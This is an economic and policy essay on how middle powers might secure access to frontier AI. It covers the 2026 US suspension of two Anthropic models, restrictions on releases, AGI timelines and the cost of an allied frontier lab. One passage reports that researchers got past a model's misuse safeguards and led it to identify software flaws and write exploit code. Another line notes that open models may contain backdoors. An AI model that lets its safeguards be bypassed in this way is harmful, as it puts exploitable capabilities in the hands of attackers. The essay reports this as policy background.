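Anthropic released two versions of its next model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners, for cyber defence.

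On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that the company disagreed with it but would obey. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

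The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that these abilities were not unusual. In the company's own tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to keep these particular abilities from anyone, since Canadians and Russians alike could get them from a Chinese company. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the government published no criteria by which outsiders could judge the decision.

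The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter saying that it needed a licence before it could provide Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. Until then, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain, the United States had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export.

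Allies received no special treatment at first. An earlier Biden administration rule, issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights but given 18 close allies preferential access. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a podcast episode about the order, features the complaint that Canadians could not use the models while the chips used to make them could still reach China through loopholes. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

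The government eased the order for Americans first. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 companies and institutions, including many of the largest American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still discussing wider access to Mythos 5 with the government, so foreign Glasswing partners had to keep waiting for the model that mattered most to middle powers' cyber defences.

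Anthropic made concessions to the government. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. It promised officials greater access to important new models before release, and staff to help test them. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests, which is a broader condition than fixing a security flaw.

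The shutdown was a mild test of how much adopters depend on American models. Customers lost Fable 5, which was three days old, but kept the models they had been using before. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, but few can have reorganised around the new model so quickly. An order to withdraw a model that Korean hospitals had used for two years would do far more harm.

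### The limits on GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when the US government asked it to give the model only to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied and began a limited preview on 26 June.

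OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026), but it may not have had much choice. Tom's Hardware reported that officials approved customers case by case and that Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against releasing the model without permission. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, after what Altman called "many changes", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

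These events have given the US government considerable power over model releases without a new law from Congress. Tech Policy Press calls this a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide which models the public may use, which only approved customers may use, and which nobody may use.

### Why Leicht expects access to narrow

Leicht had predicted something like this a few weeks earlier in his May 2026 essay *Cut Off*. He thinks that three pressures will make the best AI scarce, and that middle powers are wrong to assume competition will make it plentiful.

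Security is the most obvious reason for a developer to restrict access to its best models. A developer with a dangerous model has good reason to let defenders use it first. It also has to worry about theft of the weights from a poorly protected foreign data centre, and about distillation, which Leicht thinks has helped companies such as DeepSeek stay within six to nine months of the frontier. A company that spends billions on a model and has only six months to earn the money back will want to know who its customers are, and may refuse those it suspects of copying.

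Computing power is scarce too. Another copy of a spreadsheet program costs almost nothing to produce, but every answer from an AI model uses chips that could be serving somebody else. Leicht does not expect greater efficiency to solve this. It might make the abilities of Mythos cheap within a year, but the best model by then will probably cost even more to run than Mythos does now. Demand for AI output already appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

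Leicht's third pressure is the US government. Once officials can approve releases, they may use this power for other purposes. An intelligence agency that secretly exploits software flaws might want to delay a model that would help foreigners repair them. A president might withhold a model to win a trade dispute, as the Trump administration has threatened to withhold intelligence in trade talks.

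Leicht expects a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted defenders, most of them American, and then to companies that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else would get it a few months after its development, often only through a limited product such as a chatbot. They would get full access only when the next generation was already going through the same stages.

Events in June followed this order quite closely, but faster. The public got GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the preview began. So far Leicht looks right about who gets access first, but too pessimistic about how long everyone else must wait for general models. He looks more accurate about cyber models, since some foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 almost three months after the first Mythos.

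### Whether sellers' interests will keep access open

AI companies want foreign customers. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to supply Claude to 50,000 employees of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services across 56 countries. A developer that has borrowed heavily to build data centres can't easily give up sales to most of the world's economy.

Scarce compute threatens foreign access less than Leicht suggests. If a company can serve only half the customers who want its model, it will raise the price, and a Japanese bank that pays more than an American one will be the better customer. Scarcity would hurt poor countries and ministries with small budgets, but companies would have no reason to turn away rich foreign customers. Leicht recognises that price might decide who gets access, but doubts that European firms and governments would pay enough. His argument is stronger if politicians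 intervene, for instance by giving American firms first refusal on American AI. The White House's objection to expanding Project Glasswing suggests that officials are already thinking about who gets compute.

However, Anthropic's interest in serving its foreign customers did not protect them on 12 June, when the government stopped it from doing so. Commercial pressure may well have helped to shorten the suspension, but a middle power needs to know both that the supplier wants to sell and that the supplier's government will allow it.

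### Whether open models are enough insurance

People who think access will stay open point out that a government cannot easily keep customers from a capability that others soon publish. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but competitive models take too long to train for the models themselves to have been.

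Data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers choose among many companies' models, are better evidence of a lasting shift in what developers use. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic there in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Developers who use such a service are unusually willing to switch, so the share among hospitals or ministries is probably much lower, but the figures do show that many people find these models good enough.

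Open models are a decent fallback for routine work. If the United States cut off Canada's access to closed models, a Canadian office could switch to an open model that is perhaps three or four months behind. Open models are a worse fallback for cyber defence, where they lag further and opponents may have the best closed models.

Open weights also carry risks. Users usually can't see the data a model was trained on, and ORF Middle East warns that the model could contain backdoors. The US government might also press allies to remove Chinese models, as it did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

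### What the withdrawal of the order proves

The United States reversed its ban in less than three weeks, which suggests that cutting off foreign customers hurt American interests. The CEPA think tank argues that the ban sent European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers, and that the damage will be hard to undo. An American president who wants the world to use American AI has a strong reason not to impose another ban.

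Although the government withdrew the order, the export-control laws it relied on remain in force, so it could issue another. Officials and lawmakers are still considering further controls and licences for the most powerful models, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. In a more serious crisis, such as a large cyberattack that used an American model, the government might not relent so quickly.

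Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI models with access to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That was enough to make Europe spend heavily on its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. The comparison supports their view that promises of access are never fully credible. It is less useful for judging whether countries should respond by building their own equivalents of American models, because AI models become obsolete much faster than navigation satellites.

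### New restrictions since October

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover companies that install a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners who use one through a website or an app. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

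This exemption helps adopters, though it mainly protects the models they already have. Access to the next Kimi model is less certain, because even simplified licensing might let officials delay or refuse its release. Moonshot could also decide not to publish the weights. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to respond to Beijing's tighter controls by keeping American AI open to the world.

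American chip policy could also slow the supply of open models. Chinese developers have been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which let them avoid controls on importing them. Since 19 November, a US rule has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely.

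A country that relied on Moonshot alone would fall further behind the closed frontier if Moonshot released models less often. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when its weights were released. If each later model were also two months behind at release, the country would be two to eight months behind with a release every six months, and two to fourteen months behind with a release every twelve. Other developers would fill some of the gap, but the Chinese ones might face the same chip shortage as Moonshot, and the best American open model is already about six months behind.

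Companies can restrict access without a government order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The pause applies only to new models, so customers should be able to keep using existing ones such as Fable 5.2. It treats American and foreign customers alike, unless Anthropic gives its next model to selected partners. The last time it did so, most of the partners were American.

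The pause could also make the standard measurements misleading, because they leave out private models. If Anthropic keeps its best models private, open models will seem to catch up, while the companies and agencies with private access may be moving further ahead. A middle power that tracks only the published lag could conclude that the frontier premium is shrinking just as it begins to matter more for cyber defence.

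## How timelines and takeoff speed change the choice

Being four months behind the leader harms a country very little if the leader's economy is growing slowly, but a great deal if it is growing fast. A middle power's best strategy therefore depends on how fast AI speeds up growth and how long the country has to prepare.

### What a fixed lag costs

Suppose Japan makes every change the United States makes, but L years later, and output in both countries doubles every D years. The United States is then always L/D doublings ahead, so its output is 2^(L/D) times Japan's, ignoring the difference in the countries' sizes. If output doubles every 30 years (a little over 2 per cent growth a year), a two-year lag puts the United States ahead by a factor of 2^(2/30), or about 5 per cent. If output doubles every year, the same lag puts it ahead by a factor of 2^2, or 4. If output doubled every month,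 a six-month lag would put it ahead by a factor of 64.

| Lag | Lead if output doubles every 30 years | Every 3 years | Every year | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 64 |
| 2 years | 1.05 | 1.59 | 4 | About 17 million |

Monthly doubling is an extreme case. Davidson, who takes explosive growth seriously, expects output to double in about a year soon after AGI.

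If Japan lags the United States by a fixed amount of time, it grows just as fast and catches up once growth stops. For example, if American output doubled every month for a year and then hit a physical limit, Japan would hit the same limit six months later. The danger is what the United States could do while it had 64 times Japan's output, such as preventing Japan from ever catching up.

Most of a country's lag may come from using AI slowly, so the formula alone does not justify building models. Suppose that Japanese firms use models four months behind the best, and reorganise around AI three years later than American firms do. If output doubles every year, the total lag of three years and four months puts the United States ahead by a factor of about 10. A Japanese frontier model would remove the four months and cut the factor to 8. Getting firms to reorganise one year sooner would cut it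 to about 5. The case for building models would be stronger if the United States stopped selling its best models and the open ones fell years behind, or if AI itself did most of the reorganising, because a better model would then shorten the three-year delay as well.

### Why the lag might shrink or grow

Only the ratio of L to D matters, so faster growth does no extra harm if followers' copying speeds up in proportion. Copying might speed up this much, because AI can help engineers understand a foreign machine, and open models have caught up more quickly with each new era of AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's institute for international studies (FSI), describes the American lead as a narrow and probably shrinking window in which to shape how AI spreads.

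Other parts of the lag will not shrink so easily. A power station takes years to build and a law takes months to pass, however good the models are. Leicht and Singer (2026) observe in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. If a ministry takes 18 months to buy a model and install it for its staff, and the developer releases a better one every ten weeks, the staff will start about seven models behind.

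The lag could also grow. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI will also produce the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage can only increase. That is too strong, because followers can copy the leader and research can get harder, but even a modest difference in speed widens the lag over time. Suppose a follower starts six months behind and advances by nine months for every year the leader advances. After ten years, it is three years behind. If output doubles every 30 years, the leader's output is then about 7 per cent higher than the follower's, but if output doubles every three years, the leader's output is twice as high.

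A RAND model of competing blocs tracks how advanced each bloc's AI is, how widely the bloc uses it, and how much hardware and capital it has accumulated. The blocs converge under some conditions, but under others the gap compounds until it is essentially permanent, and neither new policies nor market competition can close it. Better AI can start this process by speeding up AI research, and so can widespread use. Fast adoption could therefore be a way to pull ahead as well as keep up, though the model compares blocs and is little help in predicting how a junior member such as Japan would fare inside one.

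### What forecasters expect

Forecasts range from next year to the 2040s or later, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg uses a less demanding milestone, which he calls "Minimal AGI". In November 2026, Legg gave it a provisional 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

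The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, looks further ahead to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything and also faster and cheaper. In its scenario *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if nobody slows down. In an August 2026 podcast from Lawfare, which covers law and national security, Kokotajlo said he expects it sooner, while 2030 is the median forecast of his co-author Thomas Larsen. In the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research during 2027.

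In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal reports a similar range from people who run the leading laboratories. Many of them believe that models will keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data, in which case superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Segal adds that other researchers are more sceptical, and that progress may need new breakthroughs or run into unexpected bottlenecks.

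Negele and colleagues used a different method to arrive at their window of 2030 to 2040 for AGI. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would rule out an early date. They wanted to know whether AGI was plausible enough for Europe to plan for, and did not try to predict a year. They also point out that a crash in AI shares would not rule out AGI, since the internet transformed society after the dotcom bubble burst.

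The sceptics' better arguments now concern open-ended work and slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a transformation that takes decades even if models keep improving, and Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Other sceptics expect progress to stall. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors and a shortage of data limits progress. American investment dries up, and Europe does well by building on open models. By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic actually sped up in 2026, though a plateau could still come later.

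Leaders of AI laboratories see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also raise money by promising rapid progress, so a finance ministry has reason both to listen to their forecasts and to discount them. It should be slower to dismiss an early date altogether, because even Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about one in five. A government that plans as if the chance were remote is more sceptical than he is.

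Experts disagree just as much about who will be able to build frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 people who work in foreign policy, security, law and related fields. Of these, 46 per cent expected only two or three actors to have the ability by 2035, while 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups by then. Only 10 per cent gave an answer near the middle of the scale, so a strategy designed for moderate concentration would suit a future that few of these experts expect.

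### What governments say they expect

Some European leaders talk as if AGI were close. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that negotiators of the current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (quoted in Negele et al.). Her forecast was roughly right if "approach" means what Mollick meant when he called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan also suggests that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI.

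European plans do not reflect this urgency. Negele and colleagues find that EU AI strategies are increasingly ambitious but still fall short of the pace and scale of global competition. They recommend that von der Leyen commission a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Draghi's report took about a year. If a new one took as long and began in early 2027, it would appear in 2028, by which time Legg thinks Minimal AGI will probably exist. Negotiators are already deciding the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, when many forecasters expect AGI.

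In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht argues that middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing, and that their surprise could make the world more volatile. Governments in "ignorance or denial" have no political reason to coordinate with each other or to make mutually beneficial deals with the leading AI powers. Von der Leyen's remark is some evidence against ignorance, but a government may not base its budget on the short timeline it announces.

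Others think Europeans hear too many such warnings. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, mocks a "Nostradamus collective" that predicts Europe will be finished in five years without frontier models. Caffarra also rejects the usual remedy, that European governments offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks to attract American data centres in return for access to American models. The forecast and the remedy need separate judgements, because subsidising a foreign company's data centre could be a bad bargain even if AGI arrives in 2028, particularly if Washington can cancel the access. If AGI arrives in 2045, the same data centre might be worth having, but the government would have had no reason to hurry or to pay so much.

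### Whether there is time to build anything

The things a country needs for AI take very different lengths of time to acquire. Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2016 and was still building it ten years later. The American company xAI set up the first part of its Colossus data centre in about four months in 2024 by using an existing factory and bringing in gas turbines. A well-funded team can also form quickly. xAI was less than two years old when it released a model close to the frontier, though it could hire from a pool of experienced researchers that Korea or Canada would find hard to match.

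The following times are rough and vary a good deal between countries.

| What the country needs | Time from decision to use | If AGI arrives in 2028 | If it arrives in 2033 | If it arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | 10 to 15 years | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Gas power station or large grid connection | 3 to 7 years | Too late | Probably in time | In time |
| Large data centre on a site with power | 1 to 3 years | Possibly in time | In time | In time, but with several changes of chips |
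| Team that can train a near-frontier model | 2 to 4 years | Probably too late | In time | In time, if funding lasts |
| AI training for existing staff | A few months to 2 years | Mostly in time | In time | In time, with regular retraining |
| New engineers from universities | 4 to 6 years | Too late | In time | In time |

The sooner AGI comes, the sooner a country without a national or allied model might suffer for it, but the less likely it is to finish one in time. Leicht has costed an allied frontier project that would take four years, according to Reed, and he expects the price to rise with every six months of delay. If the project began in January 2027, it would finish at the start of 2031, after the date by which Larsen thinks superintelligence is as likely as not to exist.

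Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance of AGI before 2031, a 40 per cent chance spread evenly over 2031 to 2040, and a 30 per cent chance that it comes later or never. A four-year project to build a frontier model, started now, would have a 30 per cent chance of finishing too late. If the government waits two years for better evidence, that chance rises to 38 per cent. A second government is 70 per cent sure that AGI will come before 2031. It has a stronger reason to want the model, but it should also see a 70 per cent chance that the project will finish too late, whatever it spends. The case for starting a frontier project is therefore strongest for governments with medium timelines, and weaker for those that expect AGI very soon.

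A project that misses the arrival of AGI may still be useful, because its value also depends on takeoff speed. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2028 and a middle power's own version follows three years later. If output doubles every 20 years, the leader's output grows by about 11 per cent during the lag. If output doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 8, and the leader's AI may have improved beyond recognition in the meantime. A government can therefore accept missing the date by a few years only if it expects a slow takeoff.

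Long timelines make slow investments worthwhile. Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil cite Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. That investment took decades to make Taiwan indispensable. A country that expects AGI in the 2040s could make a similar investment, but one that expects it in 2028 has to bargain with what it already makes.

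When superintelligence arrives also depends on policy. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The extra ten years would be enough to train engineers, connect data centres to the grid and perhaps finish a nuclear power station. Kokotajlo told Lawfare he was encouraged when 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition, which OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed, saying governments should be able to slow AI development and coordinate internationally to do so.

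However, a slowdown might not help middle powers that want to build frontier models. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, 43 per cent of respondents thought a binding international treaty would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, perhaps because they were thinking of nuclear arms control. An agreement between the United States and China could give Japan ten more years to adopt AI but forbid it to train a frontier model.

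### Four possible worlds

In their October 2026 framework for the Carnegie Endowment, Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil sort possible futures by how fast the frontier advances and how large the frontier premium is. This gives four worlds, each with a different best strategy for a middle power.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slower progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
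| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

"Adopt for Advantage" is close to the world Ding describes. Cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, and a lag of a year or two reduces output by a few per cent. Countries get ahead by using AI well, so Korea would do better to train production managers and help small suppliers than to pay for a national model that largely duplicated free ones. It could also recover from some mistakes, because a programme that failed in 2028 could start again in 2030.

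In "Transform or Die", everyone has good models and the economy changes very fast. Korea would gain little from training its own model, since it could download one almost as good. It could still fall far behind by using AI slowly. If output doubled every year, reorganising three years late would leave it with an eighth of the output it could have had. The best strategy is still adoption, but at a speed more typical of wartime. The government would have to rewrite professional licensing rules within months, find the chips and electricity to run models on a huge scale, and support workers who lost their jobs until new ones appeared. FAI argues that middle powers are well placed to transform themselves because they already have functioning economies and bureaucracies. But those bureaucracies would have to move much faster than usual, and some might block the transformation.

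"Tiered Access" combines slower progress with a large premium. The best models are much better than the alternatives, and their owners or the US government decide who may use them. Being in a lower tier hurts a country's cyber defence or drug research, but slow progress limits the damage elsewhere and leaves time to respond. A country in this position should negotiate access for the few uses that need the best models and run open models for the rest. It might also have time to build a model with allies. The access it negotiates may not last. Anthropic extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, and less than two weeks later Washington cut off all foreign users.

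Winter-Levy and colleagues use the name "Chokepoint World" for the future expected by people who are most bullish about AGI. In this scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Huge amounts of computing power bring dramatic gains, developers learn to block distillation and keep their methods secret, and American export controls help preserve the US lead in chips. The gap between American and Chinese AI grows rapidly. New models have cyber and military abilities far beyond those of Mythos, and national security agencies push to restrict them. Allied governments might still win some access for their own agencies, but the public would get very little.

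For some middle powers, the best strategy in that world is to make the United States reluctant to cut them off, either by holding a position in the AI supply chain or through some other form of interdependence. The Netherlands has such a position through ASML, and Korea has one through memory chips. Countries that mainly feel AI's effects, and supply little that its developers need, have much less to bargain with. Adoption could weaken their position further by making them more dependent on models that Washington had the means and motive to withhold.

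At the end of 2026, parts of the same economy seem to be in different worlds. A Canadian tax office can use an open model that does the office's work almost as well as the best model, and the wider economy is still growing at an ordinary rate. Both facts fit Adopt for Advantage. Canada's cyber-defence agency already faces something like Tiered Access. If the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic continues, the tax office and the agency could both move towards the faster worlds, and the agency would probably notice first.

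### What the two axes leave out

Fast progress in frontier AI may not bring fast economic growth. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, models could improve enormously while hospitals and factories changed at their usual pace. A country might then face the cyber threats of Chokepoint World while its economy resembled that of Adopt for Advantage. It would need excellent AI for defence but would not need to reorganise every firm quickly.

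The choice also depends on whether AI's strategic value is mainly military or mainly economic, a distinction drawn in AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* A great power can benefit from a weapon while keeping it to itself, but it gets the economic value of AI only by spreading it through its own economy, and ideally through those of its allies. The same premium could therefore leave Japan cut off if AI's value is mainly military, but a welcome customer if it is mainly economic. Models that write ordinary software can also find flaws in it, so governments may have trouble restricting the military uses without losing the economic ones.

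The frontier premium compares the best models with cheap alternatives, but it does not show how many companies sell the best ones, which affects how much of the gain a German factory could keep. The Centre for Future Generations partly accounts for this by arranging its five scenarios by the speed of progress and the concentration of AI development. Neither pair of axes covers both the premium and the number of sellers, since development can be highly concentrated while open models remain good enough.

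Winter-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that their two variables, speed and premium, are not independent. If progress comes mainly from spending more on computing power, for example, it may be both faster and harder for followers to match. That makes Chokepoint World more likely than it would be if the two varied separately, so a government should not treat the four worlds as equally likely.

Governments can also influence which scenario occurs. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy, describes eight scenarios that differ in how powerful AI becomes, how hard it is to catch up, and whether China invests heavily at the frontier. It advises policymakers to assign probabilities for each factor, and notes that their decisions can change those probabilities a little. Middle powers have some of this influence too. The Dutch government, for example, helps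 decide which chipmaking machines China can buy. Tighter controls might preserve an ally's lead, but they would also slow the Chinese developers whose open models are Europe's main fallback.

### Matching a strategy to beliefs

A government that expects slow takeoff can put adoption first whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045. If AGI comes early, the government has less time to train people beforehand, but a slow takeoff lets it keep training them afterwards. It could also wait to see whether suppliers restrict access before deciding whether to build its own model.

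A government that expects a fast takeoff within about three years has few options and should favour measures that take months, starting with access. Forethought thinks that hosting American data centres could help because it would give AI companies more leverage with the US government. The more a country uses frontier AI, the more revenue AI companies would lose if it were cut off. Middle powers could also buy shares in AI companies once those companies go public. Buying shares is the quickest of these measures, and would bring in some income even if the country's own adoption went badly. But a minority shareholder could not stop an American president from cutting off exports, and the United States could tax or freeze the holding.

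Close alignment with one superpower is also quick. Chatham House considers it the most rational option for some countries, including those with acute security threats or limited technical capacity, because it gives them advanced technology without the cost of developing it. But it leaves them with fewer options if the superpower's priorities change. Someone who expects a fast takeoff in 2028 might accept that because there is no time for anything better, whereas on a slow takeoff they would expect the country to lose decades of independence over a problem it had time to solve in other ways.

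A frontier-building strategy makes most sense for a government that expects AGI in the 2030s, a fast takeoff and a large premium, because it would have time to finish a model and a strong reason to want one. The government would also have to believe that suppliers will close off access. If the best models stay on sale at a tolerable price, adopting them a year sooner is worth more than removing a four-month lag. Finally, it would have to commit the money well before the takeoff, because a four-year project started once growth was visibly accelerating would be too late.

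## Building a frontier model as the answer

A middle power that fears losing access to the best AI could try to make its own. The case for doing so needs four premises:

1. Frontier models will decide which countries are rich and secure.
2. The countries that make them may refuse to share them.
3. A middle power, or a group of them, can reach the frontier in time.
4. Having the model would prevent the loss.

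Some critics reject the argument from the start. Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the world order. But Washington withheld its best models in June 2026 and the world order survived, so the second premise is hard to dismiss. A government could accept the first two premises and still waste its money, because its project might never reach the frontier or might produce a model that protected nobody.

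### National models with other aims

Many projects that governments call "frontier" or "sovereign" are not attempts to match the best models. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The contest, called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, asked for a model with more than 400 billion parameters, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has seven times that minimum and still trails the best closed models.

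A language model of this kind can be good value. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) finds that governments want national AI partly to keep sensitive data out of foreign hands and partly to suit their own languages and cultures. A Maltese court needs accurate transcripts in Maltese, and a public model should be judged by whether it produces better ones than an adapted open-weight model would. Japan's Noetra project, which trains models for robots and factories, also has a sensible purpose that does not require beating OpenAI.

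Calling a project "frontier" can do harm. Leicht warned in *Import Imperatives* that a government that has put a couple of hundred million into a "frontier" initiative will be tempted to keep waiting for results, because admitting failure is embarrassing. SPRIND, Germany's innovation agency, is running a €125 million competition to create three European frontier labs, which it describes as a first step towards larger funding. The one detailed budget for an allied frontier project is more than 3,000 times the size of SPRIND's competition.

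### What Europe has and what the leaders have

The United States has about 14 times as much AI computing capacity as the other G7 countries combined, based on figures in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* expects Europe's share to rise from roughly 5 per cent to 8 per cent in 2028, then fall to just above 5 per cent by 2031 because others will build faster.

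A frontier project would not need to match all of that American capacity, since most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI also points out. But it would need far more money than Europe has offered. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU's plan for up to seven AI "gigafactories" totals about €30 billion, or roughly 5 per cent of that amount, and the EU hopes private investors will provide €20 billion of it.

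Electricity appears to be less of an obstacle than money. Europe 2031 forecasts about 373 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, so a 5 per cent share would give Europe about 19 gigawatts, several times what one frontier project needs. But most of those data centres would have other customers, and getting power quickly is difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre economics and found that connection speed matters more than energy prices or taxes. A one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a year's delay to a 5.5-gigawatt project would cost about $27 billion, not counting the effect of falling further behind competitors.

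The scarcest researchers already work for American labs. A project would have to hire several thousand technical staff, most of them with experience at a frontier company, because much of the knowledge at those companies is unpublished. Leicht calls this recruitment a mostly legal form of industrial espionage. It may soon work less well, since the labs increasingly keep each team's work secret from their other teams.

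### How Leicht came to cost an allied project

Throughout 2025, Leicht advised middle powers not to try to build frontier models. He recommended that they instead buy enough computing power to run essential AI at home and concentrate on things that would become more valuable as intelligence became cheap, such as robots and factories. He added that catching up would obviously be a good idea if it were possible. In February 2026 he was just as pessimistic, observing that even the most ambitious middle-power plans would only match America's capacity of the year before.

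*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written within days of the June suspension, proposes that allied democracies spend $500 billion over four years on a frontier lab. Leicht had come to think it more likely that the best models would matter enormously and that the US government would be too erratic to rely on, though he had not found a cheaper way to reach the frontier. If both are true, he argues, only a country with its own frontier model is safe, and every other policy amounts to hoping that a solution will appear.

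Leicht still does not recommend starting. He invites readers to treat the essay as either a plan or a demonstration that the plan is absurd, and by October, according to Caffarra, he was again urging European industry to integrate with American labs. His half-hearted support for building makes his budget more credible, because he has no reason to make the project look cheap.

### Where the $500 billion comes from

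| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, in data centres using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Rented computers and repurposed public supercomputers, to start work at once | $25 billion |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying the useful parts of companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
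| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Payments to voters, industries and regions that might object | $80 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

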